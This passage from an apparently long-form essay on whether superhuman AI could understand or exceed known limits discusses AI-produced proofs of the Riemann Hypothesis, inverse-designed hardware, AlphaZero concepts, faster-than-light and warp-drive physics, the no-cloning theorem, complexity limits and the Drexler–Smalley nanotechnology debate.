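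Checking the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took one day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) goes through Buzzard's four questions. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, because it was part of Mathlib before the proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

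Human reading of proofs looks slow and unreliable by comparison. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

A few days after the release, Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes*, 2026). In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao had ranked three AI-assisted results of that day by how "digested" they were, and put this one last. From a first look, he thought the argument used the full power of the Langlands program, a web of connections between number theory and other fields that mathematicians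 have been developing since the 1960s. By 1 December, the number theorist Jack Thorne could lecture on the proof to a packed theatre in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Aaronson expected that distilling the proof's ideas would take years.

The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a real case of an explanation too long to use. A written version would take about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had first said more than 250,000, but later admitted that this was a joke. Reading 60,000 pages at ten pages a day, which is fast for research mathematics, would take more than 16 years. But the length of a first proof is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one, which is probably much shorter. Alpöge bet that most of his proof was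 unnecessary. In another case, an AI formalization of a theorem on packing spheres in 24 dimensions was pruned from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000.

The ideas also appear to be human ones. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. He recalls that five weeks earlier Tao had said the problem needed something beyond current AI, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Tao was wrong about who could invent a proof and when, but he and his colleagues recognised its ingredients almost at once.

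Some people do not accept that the result is a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something that people can share and understand, and that gives them insight. The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), complained that no human could reasonably claim to understand the document or take responsibility for it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants mathematicians to give academic credit for what he calls motivated explanations, because proving theorems is no longer a good sign that someone has understood something.

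It seems better to call the result a proof and admit that it doesn't yet do everything people want from one. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had derived hundreds of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of them became usable at once, before anybody understood why the hypothesis is true. Most people already use technology without understanding it, and everyone could end up using the products of a superhuman mind in the same way.

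Mathematics is a very favourable case for checking, however, because a theorem has an exact statement and a correct proof has no side effects. There is no list of axioms from which a program could prove that a new drug or power plant is safe. The speed with which people confirmed the Riemann proof is therefore little evidence of how fast they could confirm anything that has to work in the physical world.

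### Designs that only have to work

Engineers have had a milder version of the same experience. A wireless chip contains metal structures that guide, split and filter radio waves. Human designers usually pick a familiar shape and adjust its dimensions. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives and integrated circuits* (Karahan, Liu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024, *Nature Communications*) describes another method. The researchers divided the surface into a grid of tiny squares, each either metal or empty, and trained a neural network to predict how any pattern would affect radio waves. A search program then changed the pattern until the predicted performance matched the target, which it could do within minutes. Even a grid of 20 by 20 squares allows 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns, more than 10¹²⁰, and human designers had explored only the few with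 regular shapes.

The designs look like random blotches. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said in Princeton's announcement that humans "cannot really understand them". People do understand them in the sense that an ordinary simulation can predict what any of the patterns will do, using laws of electromagnetism that are more than 150 years old. But nobody has a short explanation of why one particular square is metal and its neighbour is not, and there may be none. The team could check the designs by simulating them in full, building some and measuring them. Sengupta also warned that the software produces faulty arrangements that human designers have to correct, so the designers need to understand enough to recognise a mistake.

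In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (*Physical Review X*, 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari tried to go further and explain what the machine had found. They searched for better instruments to detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding black holes send out. Existing detectors split a laser beam, send the halves down long arms and compare them when they return. The search program started with a large general layout of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters and adjusted it to reduce the noise in a simulation. The researchers published 50 of the resulting designs. For some kinds of signal, the best would let astronomers observe up to 50 times the volume of space that a planned next-generation detector could. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, that means seeing up to nearly four times as far.

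In some designs, the program had rediscovered tricks that physicists already used. The researchers worked out the ideas behind several of the unfamiliar ones and published the full collection partly so that others could study the rest. Rana Adhikari later told the science writer Anil Ananthaswamy that the raw output had looked like an incomprehensible mess with no sense of symmetry. After tidying up one design, the team spent months finding out why it worked. The program had added a ring, three kilometres around, in which light circulated before it reached the detector. This reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried in this way.

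The eventual explanation was again one that physicists could have thought of. These designs are weaker evidence than the proofs, because nobody has built any of the detectors. A simulation tests a design only against the physics and noise sources included in it, so it can't reveal a noise source that was left out.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

These ideas may seem familiar to people because people supplied them. The models behind the 2026 proofs learned from human mathematics, so it would be odd if they used concepts that no mathematician could recognise. An AI that had not learned from human mathematics might reason in much stranger ways. The detector search did not learn from human designs, but it relied on a human theory of optics.

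AlphaZero is a better test. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave this program the rules of chess but no human games, and let it play against itself until it was far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues (2023) asked whether the best human players could learn something new from it.

AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. To find concepts to teach, the researchers first looked for patterns in these numbers that separated positions where the program followed one line of play from positions where it rejected a similar one. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and kept those that seemed more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They also tested whether each concept could be taught by showing examples of it to a weaker version of the program. They kept the concept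 only if that version then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions of the same kind.

Four leading grandmasters each first solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, and received no feedback. They then saw similar positions along with AlphaZero's moves, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers gave them no explanation in words and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

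All four players improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points, or one to five more correct answers in a round of 12 or 16 puzzles. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain may come from getting used to the puzzles. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved by luck one time in 16. The result is encouraging, but it would need many more players to be convincing.

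The AlphaZero experiment counts against the idea that a mind with no human teachers must be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a goldfish's. Grandmasters seem to have learned something new from a few examples, in a game that people have studied for centuries. But the researchers had first thrown out every concept that a weaker program failed to learn, so their experiment could not measure how much of AlphaZero's skill cannot be taught.

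## Faster-than-light travel and other limits on any intelligence

A machine that nobody can explain may still obey every known law of physics. Whether superhuman minds could build things that physics now seems to forbid is a separate question. Yudkowsky gave the boldest answer in Hanson's 1998 discussion, writing, "Our bodies, our stupidity, our physics, and our society will evaporate." He counted the physics of everyday objects among the foundations of our world that would not survive.

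Yudkowsky's example was a basketball in flight, whose septillions of particles together just trace a curve that a simple formula describes. He thought a superintelligence would turn the ball's matter into a computer, use a tiny part of its power to simulate the ball, and have 10³⁹ operations a second left over. Quantum mechanics limits how fast any object can pass from one distinguishable state to another, and in 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd put the limit at about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second for a kilogram of matter. Yudkowsky's basketball computer is hundreds of billions of times slower than that. It would put the ball's matter to a different use under the same physical laws, whereas a faster-than-light ship would require new physics.

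In his replies to the commentators, Vinge wrote that he did not expect superhuman minds to discover first causes or to compute effectively with infinite numbers.

Michael Nielsen argued that Vinge's position needs three hypotheses. The first is that AI will come to dominate every area of life in which human superiority has mattered. The second is that we could then predict nothing. The third, which Nielsen called the Defeatist Hypothesis, is that new technology will make possible anything physics allows, so there is no point in trying to predict. He found the first highly questionable and the other two far too pessimistic. Even if technology reaches the limits of physics, we can still work out where many of those limits are. We can reject a perpetual-motion machine without seeing the plans, because conservation of energy applies even to machines nobody has thought of yet. Gregory Benford,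 a physicist and novelist, made the same point in his comment, writing that those who pass through a singularity will still have to contend with the laws of the universe and won't fly faster than light.

### How a reply could arrive before the question

Nielsen's main example was Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity. School algebra is enough to prove that, if the theory is right, anyone who can send signals faster than light can also send them into the past.

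Measure time in years and distance in light-years, so that the speed of light is 1. Suppose that an event happens at time t and distance x as measured from Earth. The crew of a ship receding at speed v will measure a different time t′ and distance x′ for the same event. The Lorentz transformation gives them:

x′ = γ(x − vt), t′ = γ(t − vx), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²).

The surprising part is the vx in the formula for time. Because of it, two distant events that are simultaneous for us are not simultaneous for the crew. Without it, they would not measure the same speed of light as we do. (With it, a light ray that obeys x = t also obeys x′ = t′.)

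Suppose a transmitter on Earth sends messages at twice the speed of light, and a relay ship with an identical transmitter is receding from Earth at v = 0.9. Then γ = 1/√0.19, or about 2.294.

1. Earth sends a message at t = 0 and x = 0. It covers 2 light-years in 1 year, so it reaches the ship at t = 1 and x = 2.
2. For the crew, the message arrives at t′ = 2.294 × (1 − 1.8) = −1.835 and x′ = 2.294 × (2 − 0.9) = 2.524. Earth sent it at t′ = 0, so by their measurements it arrived 1.835 years before it left.
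3. The crew see Earth receding at 0.9, with its position given by x′ = −0.9t′. When the message arrives, Earth is at x′ = 1.652, which is 0.872 light-years from the ship.
4. The crew answer at once, at twice the speed of light by their own measurements. The answer gains on Earth at 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 light-years a year, so it catches up after 0.872/1.1 = 0.793 years, at t′ = −1.043.
5. On Earth x = 0, so t′ = γt. The date on Earth is therefore t = −1.043/2.294 = −0.455.

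The answer reaches Earth about five and a half months before anyone sends the message. If the people on Earth have resolved to send the message only if no answer has arrived, this leads to a contradiction, because they will send it if and only if they don't send it.

A slower relay can also deliver the answer before the question is sent. If both transmitters send signals at u times the speed of light, this happens whenever the ship recedes faster than 2u/(1 + u²) times the speed of light. For u = 2, the threshold is 80% of the speed of light. For signals a million times faster than light, it is about 600 metres a second, roughly the speed of Concorde.

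Step 4 depends on the crew's transmitter working for them as ours works for us. It might not if there were one special state of rest and every faster-than-light signal moved forward in time relative to it. Then no loop could arise, but the basic principle of relativity would be false. Physicists have looked for such a state since the 1880s and have not found one.

Physicists have tested the light-speed limit directly. A proton in the Large Hadron Collider has so much energy that Newton's formula would put its speed at about 120 times that of light. It actually travels about three metres per second slower than light.

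The light-speed limit still allows very long journeys. Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron (2026), in *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes*, cite a calculation by the physicist Edwin McMillan showing that a steadily accelerating traveller could cover 1.2 billion light-years while ageing 21 years. More than a billion years would pass on Earth, because the traveller would still be slower than light. Reaching the journey's final speed would take over a billion times the energy contained in the ship's own mass.

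### Warp drives

In 1994 the Mexican physicist Miguel Alcubierre found an apparent way around the light-speed limit. Relativity restricts how fast things move through the space around them, but distant parts of space can separate at any speed, and cosmologists think they separated faster than light just after the Big Bang. Alcubierre described a bubble that contracts the space in front of it and expands the space behind.

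The bubble is defined by a formula for intervals in space and time, which Le (2026), in *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes*, writes as

ds² = −dt² + (dx − vf dt)² + dy² + dz².

Here v is the speed of the bubble, and f is close to 1 inside it and falls to 0 outside. Light follows paths where ds = 0, so a forward ray moves at vf + 1. Far from the bubble its speed is 1, as usual. Inside, its speed is v + 1, so a ship moving at v never overtakes the light beside it. The crew feel no acceleration, and their clocks run at the same rate as clocks on Earth.

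Alcubierre got this result by using Einstein's equations backwards. Physicists usually start with some matter and work out how it bends space and time. He started with the shape he wanted and worked out what matter would produce it. Anyone can do this for any shape, so a "solution" of the equations is no evidence that suitable matter exists. For Alcubierre's bubble, observers who are not carried along by outside forces would measure an energy density of

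−(v²/32π) × (y² + z²)/r² × (df/dr)²,

where r is the distance from the centre, in units that make the gravitational constant and the speed of light equal to 1. Apart from the minus sign, every factor is positive or a square. The bubble wall therefore needs negative energy at any speed, even a walking pace. *The Warp Drive* (2025) tries starting with ordinary matter instead, in the form of dust without pressure, and finds that the density of the dust has to be zero.

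Negative energy exists in tiny amounts. Two metal plates a thousandth of a millimetre apart attract each other because the vacuum between them has slightly less energy than empty space elsewhere. The deficit in each cubic centimetre is equivalent to the mass of about three hydrogen atoms, which is far less than the mass of the plates.

For a bubble of radius R with a wall of thickness D, the total negative energy is roughly v²R²/12D. A bubble with a radius of 100 metres and a wall one metre thick, moving at the speed of light, would need about half the mass of the Sun. But quantum theory also seems to limit how much negative energy can exist and for how long. Michael Pfenning and Larry Ford applied this limit in 1997 and found that the wall could be at most about a hundred times as thick as the smallest length that has a clear meaning in physics. The formula then gives about 7 × 10⁶² kilograms,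 billions of times the mass of all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. In 1999 Chris Van Den Broeck reduced this to a few times the mass of the Sun with a bubble that is microscopic on the outside but roomy inside. That is still far more negative energy than the traces physicists have found.

The crew couldn't steer the bubble either. If the bubble travels at twice the speed of light, a light ray sent forwards from the ship slows down relative to the bubble as it enters the front wall. Where f has fallen to one half, the ray moves at 2 × ½ + 1 = 2 times the speed of light, as fast as the bubble, and gets no further into the wall. The crew can't affect the outer part of the front wall, so somebody would have to set up the bubble from outside, perhaps along the whole route. Barzegar and colleagues also mention a calculation by Stefano Finazzi and others in which radiation builds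 up exponentially at one of the bubble's horizons and probably destroys the bubble.

Since 2021, several physicists have proposed warp drives that run on positive energy. Some looked better than they were because their inventors calculated the energy for only one observer. A moving observer can find negative energy where one at rest finds none, so a proper test must cover every possible observer. Le tested four designs this way, including the one in Rodal's *A warp drive with predominantly positive invariant energy density* (2025). All four needed matter that violates the weakest of the standard conditions on energy. In Rodal's design, checking only the usual observer missed about 73 percent of the sampled points in the warp bubble's wall where some observer would measure negative energy.

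Designs that stay below the speed of light have done better. In 2021 Alexey Bobrick and Gianni Martire argued that any warp drive is a shell of coasting material, and so needs an engine like any other vehicle. In 2024 Jared Fuchs and colleagues, including Bobrick and Martire, published a design for such a shell that satisfies all the energy conditions. The shell has more than twice the mass of Jupiter and a radius of about 20 metres. It travels at a constant speed, but the team doesn't say how it would reach that speed. Barzegar and colleagues doubt that the matter Fuchs's team assumed is consistent with the shape of space the team calculated. They think that most claims for physical warp drives need reassessing, for reasons that go beyond negative energy.

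No one has proved that every faster-than-light drive needs negative energy. Ken Olum proved in 1998 that this is true for one definition of faster-than-light travel, but Barak Shoshany and Ben Snodgrass argue that one of his assumptions fails for some drives, including Alcubierre's bubble. Greg Huey has proposed a drive that uses thin, infinitely large membranes, and he argues that it needs no negative energy. But in the relay example, the answer arrives before the message is sent, whatever faster-than-light method carries them. Allen Everett pointed out in 1996 that two fast enough bubbles, one for the message and one for the answer, would create the same loop.

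### Copying unknown quantum states

Nielsen also gave the example of a limit that physicists had long overlooked. In 1982 two groups showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen concluded that even people with a complete theory of nature may still have a lot to learn about what it forbids.

The proof is short. A quantum bit can be in state 0, in state 1, or in a combination a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Suppose that a machine can copy both basic states, so that it turns |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the machine must treat each part of a combination as it would treat that part alone. It therefore turns a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into

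a|0⟩|0⟩ + b|1⟩|1⟩.

Two real copies would instead be (a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩), which multiplies out to

a²|0⟩|0⟩ + ab|0⟩|1⟩ + ab|1⟩|0⟩ + b²|1⟩|1⟩.

The two expressions agree only if a or b is zero, in which case the state wasn't a combination to begin with.

The proof of this limit was partly a response to Nick Herbert, an American physicist who had designed a faster-than-light telegraph. In his design, two people share a pair of linked particles. The sender chooses one of two measurements, which affects the kinds of state the receiver's particle can be in. The receiver can't work out the sender's choice from a single particle, but could from a thousand copies of it. The theorem ruled out the perfect copier this would require. Imperfect copiers are possible, but the best one that works equally well on every state makes two copies, each with a fidelity of 5/6, which isn't good enough for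 the telegraph.

### Problems that no computer can solve quickly

Nielsen also wanted to identify limits on thinking itself. Mathematicians have proved that certain problems are out of reach however clever the method. His example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. Any ordinary method takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the description. He said that quantum computers couldn't solve it efficiently either, which was more than anyone had proved. Such proofs do exist for other problems. In 1972 Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer showed that checking whether certain search patterns match exactly the same texts takes an exponentially growing amount of memory. Quantum computers can't solve this problem efficiently either, because an ordinary computer with a modest amount of memory can simulate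 a fast quantum calculation, given enough time.

These problems are rather artificial. Most of the useful ones belong to a class called NP, in which a proposed answer is easy to check. Lance Fortnow's example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed list means checking only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible one. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. Most experts believe, though nobody has proved, that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no method can solve every problem in NP quickly.

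A limit that people believe in but haven't proved may turn out not to exist. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), from 1999, concerned a standard NP problem that involves setting n switches to satisfy a long list of simple requirements. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, any method would need at least 2 raised to some fixed fraction of n. In 2016 Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity) that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove a stronger version in the near future. In October 2026 OpenAI's model refuted both versions with a method that takes about 2 to the power n log log n/√log n steps, ignoring constants. This exponent shrinks as a fraction of n as n grows. Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards, and a month later Cook (2026) reported a simpler one in *An elementary refutation of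 ETH*.

This changed nothing in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and requirements, while the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm also gives no faster way to solve other well-known NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities.

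AI has also proved new limits. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s that resembles P ≠ NP but concerns only calculations built from addition and multiplication. The central example is a pair of formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, both are sums of n! products and differ only in their signs. When n = 20, each sum has more than two billion billion products, but the minus signs allow so much cancellation that a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

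The new proofs show that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent of a table with n rows eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. *VP ≠ VNP* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound as 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3), up to a constant in the exponent. This bound overtakes higher powers of n very slowly. If the constant is 1, it is only about n to the power 2.7 for a table with a million rows. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so the true number could lie almost anywhere between the two.

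Fortnow does not think the result brings a proof of P ≠ NP within reach, because ordinary computers can do more than add and multiply. After the exponential time hypothesis was disproved, Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he raised it to 96 percent and added that a proof might come the next day or in a year. Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime, from people or machines. He may be right, but he admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that in 2022 he did not imagine AI finding proofs like these within five years.

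Even a proof of P ≠ NP would restrict superhuman minds less than it might seem to, because it would rule out only a fast method that always works. For example, the AI search program that designed the wireless chips quickly found very good patterns for the chip's small grid without trying them all. Lloyd estimated that everything in the observable universe, treated as one computer, could have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, which is too few to try every pattern on that grid. Fortnow says that, apart from breaking codes, he is running out of practical problems for which people would still need P = NP.

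### Which impossibilities could fall

Vinge replied to Benford that at least some of the barriers we regard as immutable may be misconceptions. Physicists have no accepted theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics, and a drive that bends space with negative energy depends on both. Experts have also been wrong about what is possible. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor.

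Rutherford, however, was guessing about engineering. No law of physics forbade a reactor, and he didn't know of a way to build one. Under Clarke's first law, which covers this kind of case, a distinguished but elderly scientist who says that something is impossible is very probably wrong. Such a guess is weak evidence about what a much cleverer mind could do, and so is the failure of many clever people to find a method. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a two-year-old list of reasons to believe that P ≠ NP. The first is that many people had tried and failed to find a fast method, though the list includes the caveat that this is not mathematical evidence. This reason is weaker still now that machines solve problems on which people had worked for decades.

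Well-tested laws have a much better record. Einstein replaced Newton's theory of motion, but the new theory had to agree with the old one wherever people had already tested it, and it added a speed limit that Newton's didn't have. When a law fails, it usually fails in conditions that nobody has examined. Chemists had good evidence that one element never turns into another, until they studied radioactivity. A future theory might allow faster-than-light signals in some equally unfamiliar conditions, but it would have to explain why every test so far has come out as if they were impossible. In 2011 an Italian laboratory reported neutrinos arriving 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have, but a loose cable turned out to be the main cause of the result.

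A correct theorem can't be disproved, but its assumptions may not hold in the real world. In 1873 Ernst Abbe calculated that a light microscope can't separate points closer together than about half the wavelength of the light. His calculation was sound, but it assumed that all the points shine at once. More than a century later, microscopists got around the limit by making neighbouring molecules glow at different times. The theorem about copying also depends on an assumption, that quantum mechanics is exactly linear. If it turned out to be very slightly non-linear, a copier might be possible. Experimenters have looked for such a deviation and have not found one.

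A superhuman mind would probably find more loopholes like the one in Abbe's diffraction limit than we have, and it would prove many experts' guesses about engineering wrong. It is much less likely to get around the speed of light. It would have to overturn a law that has passed every test for more than a century, and then explain what happens if someone receives an answer before asking the question and decides not to ask it.

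## Molecular nanotechnology: allowed by physics, but how reachable?

The laws of physics allow molecular nanotechnology. According to Time's *The Engines of Creation*, even sceptics admit this, though they would not say the same of a warp drive. Supporters promise things that most people would find magical, such as a desktop factory that turns cheap chemicals into a huge range of products, including more factories. People have argued for forty years about whether anyone could build one.

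### An arm that does chemistry

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, first described the idea in a 1981 paper and made it famous with his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He worked out the physics in his doctoral thesis at MIT and in a textbook, *Nanosystems* (1992).

Chemists usually mix enormous numbers of molecules and rely on random motion to bring them together. Drexler wanted a machine to hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot, a method he called mechanosynthesis. The assembler in his first book is a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. A tape controls the arm's movements, conveyors supply groups of atoms, and each group bonds to the workpiece on contact.

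The arm also has to release the carbon it places. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, describes one of Drexler's solutions. The tool holds carbon by a double bond, which is made up of two different kinds of bond, and pushes the carbon onto the workpiece, where it attaches. A quarter turn of the tool breaks one of the two bonds, and a pull breaks the other.

A smaller arm can make more movements per second because each movement covers less distance. If an arm a metre long makes one movement a second, an arm 100 nanometres long whose tip travels at the same speed makes ten million. Drexler assumed a lower rate of about a million operations a second, roughly the rate at which the fastest enzymes process molecules.

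A single arm would still be far too slow. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so an arm that placed a million a second would take 1.6 trillion years. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that looked into the technology, cites Drexler's figure for a whole factory, which is a kilogram in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. With each arm placing a million atoms a second, this would take 5 × 10¹⁵ arms. But *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) puts one arm with its supports at about ten million atoms, so all the arms together would weigh only about a gram. Larger machines would then join the tiny parts into bigger ones. If each part were made of a thousand smaller ones, it would take ten levels of assembly to get from molecules to a car.

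Heat makes the arm tremble, so it sometimes misses. The chance of finding its tip a distance d from the target falls roughly as

exp(−sd²/2kT),

where s is the arm's stiffness, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Take a miss of 0.1 nanometres, about two-thirds of the length of a bond between carbon atoms. At room temperature, with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, this factor is about 6 in a million. With three times the stiffness it is about 2 in 10 million billion. This is why Drexler wanted to build with diamond-like materials, and how he could arrive at an error rate as low as 10⁻¹⁵ for his arm.

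Even at that rate, a kilogram made atom by atom would contain about 50 billion mistakes, so the factory would have to reject bad parts or use designs that tolerate them. A simple assembler could work with a much higher error rate. Freitas and Merkle say Drexler's smallest one has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, with an acceptable error rate of 10⁻⁸. If it placed one atom at a time at that error rate, about four in five of its copies would be perfect.

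### Why cells are only partial proof

Living cells already contain programmable assemblers. A ribosome makes a protein by joining amino acids in the order that a molecule of RNA specifies. It adds about 20 amino acids a second and gets roughly one in a thousand wrong, so about a quarter of proteins with 300 amino acids would contain a mistake. Robert Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* quotes an admirer who was impressed that such soft, jostled parts could work so accurately.

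Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* calls biology an "irrefutable proof of concept" for complex systems built from individually placed molecules. Biology does show that neither heat nor quantum uncertainty rules out molecular machines. Algae a few thousandths of a millimetre across, for example, use sunlight to build copies of themselves and can double their numbers in less than a day.

But ribosomes work in water and make only chains of amino acids. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a later edition of his first book, Drexler notes that protein machines are unusually flexible because many of their bonds can bend or rotate. Cells therefore show that soft, wet machines can build things from instructions and copy themselves, but not that hard, dry machines can.

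In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the absence of diamond machines in nature is only weak evidence that they can't be built. They explain that evolution mostly proceeds by small changes that are each useful on their own. The weak forces that fold proteins suit this process because a mutation often makes a protein work slightly differently instead of wrecking it. A manipulator arm made of diamond would be useless until it was complete, so evolution would be very unlikely to find it even if engineers could. This is a good reason not to treat biology as an upper limit, but it doesn't show how to build the arm.

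### Fingers, water and the wrong reaction

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in *Scientific American* in September 2001, he wrote that we would "never" see Drexler's robots. Drexler replied with an open letter in 2003, and that December *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it with three more letters.

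Smalley's article had made two objections, one of which he called "fat fingers". An atom's bonds depend on the exact positions of all the atoms nearby, so he thought a machine inserting one atom would need a separate finger to control each of the others. An ordinary reaction involves 5 to 15 atoms in a space about a nanometre wide, and that many fingers, themselves made of atoms, would not fit.

Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His tool would hold a whole molecule, whose atoms stay in place because they are already bonded to one another. Freitas and Merkle added that many reactions have only two participants, so one can sit on a surface while a tip moves the other. The chemists Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho had already joined single molecules to single atoms in this way. Smalley wrote back that larger building blocks would need even more fingers, but his reply didn't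 explain how Lee and Ho had done it with one tip.

Smalley's other objection, "sticky fingers", was that an atom would cling to the tool and often fail to come off in the right place. Some atoms surely would, but ribosomes release the proteins they build. To show that the problem is fundamental, Smalley would have had to rule out every possible tool, including the one that twists and pulls.

Drexler had mentioned enzymes and ribosomes as things that do precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley wrote in his first letter that an assembler using them would need water, and so couldn't make anything that water destroys. Biology can't make a crystal of silicon, or steel, or most of the other materials that modern technology depends on. Some enzymes do work in other liquids, as chemists had shown in the 1980s, but they still can't make steel. Drexler's factory, however, would use conveyors and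 positioning devices, with no enzymes or solvent. Smalley complained that Drexler had stopped discussing real chemistry.

Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. If a robot arm pushes two molecules together, he wrote, they will react, but usually not in the way you want. Ten atoms together have 30 coordinates, and an arm that holds a molecule directly controls only six, three for its position and three for its rotation. The rest depend on how the atoms interact. Drexler thought that engineers could choose molecules that reliably react as intended, and that keeping them apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley expected the list of reactions that work to be "a very, very short list".

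Neither man could settle this in 2003, because it depended on experiments that nobody had done. Drexler had shown that Smalley's claim of impossibility was much too strong, but not that the list was long enough to build a factory. Freitas and Merkle were right that a single working design would prove the idea feasible, whereas a proof of impossibility has to cover every design. But an idea can therefore remain unrefuted for a very long time without anyone building it.

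Drexler ended his open letter with a remark by Smalley, a scientist he respected. Smalley had said that when scientists say something is possible, they are probably underestimating how long it will take, and that when they say it is impossible, they are probably wrong.

### The 2006 review

Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, whether people could manufacture things by molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves. The Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) concluded that this would work for materials and simple devices but would not be enough for very complex objects. Self-assembly has no way to correct errors, so as the number of parts grows, a serious mistake becomes more likely, until hardly any product works.

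They then considered the kind of machines Drexler proposed. According to Open Philanthropy, they found no specific flaw in his calculations but did not rely on them. They concluded that nobody could reliably predict such machines' range of reactions, speed, error rates or energy efficiency. Computer models could show that a structure would be stable once built, but not how to build it with tools that didn't exist. The experts compared Drexler's work both to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, published about forty years before a rocket reached space, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

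The Council recommended funding experiments to test the theory, which seems the right response to a disagreement about experiments. Open Philanthropy's staff later interviewed five people who knew the field, and most found some form of the technology plausible in principle. Drexler and one other thought it might take less than a decade with enough money and agreement on a method. The other three expected it to take longer.

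### What people have built

In 1989 researchers at IBM used a scanning tunnelling microscope to push 35 xenon atoms into place, spelling the company's name. The microscope moves a very sharp needle across a surface and measures a tiny electric current. The experiment was an impressive demonstration of positioning, but it involved little chemistry, since the atoms were only weakly attached to the surface, which had to be extremely cold.

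Researchers later worked with more strongly bonded atoms. In the 1990s a group at the University of Illinois covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen and used a needle to remove chosen hydrogen atoms, leaving a pattern that survived at room temperature. Australian scientists then used the gaps to put single phosphorus atoms into silicon. In 2025 a Sydney company that uses this method described a quantum processor with 11 quantum bits.

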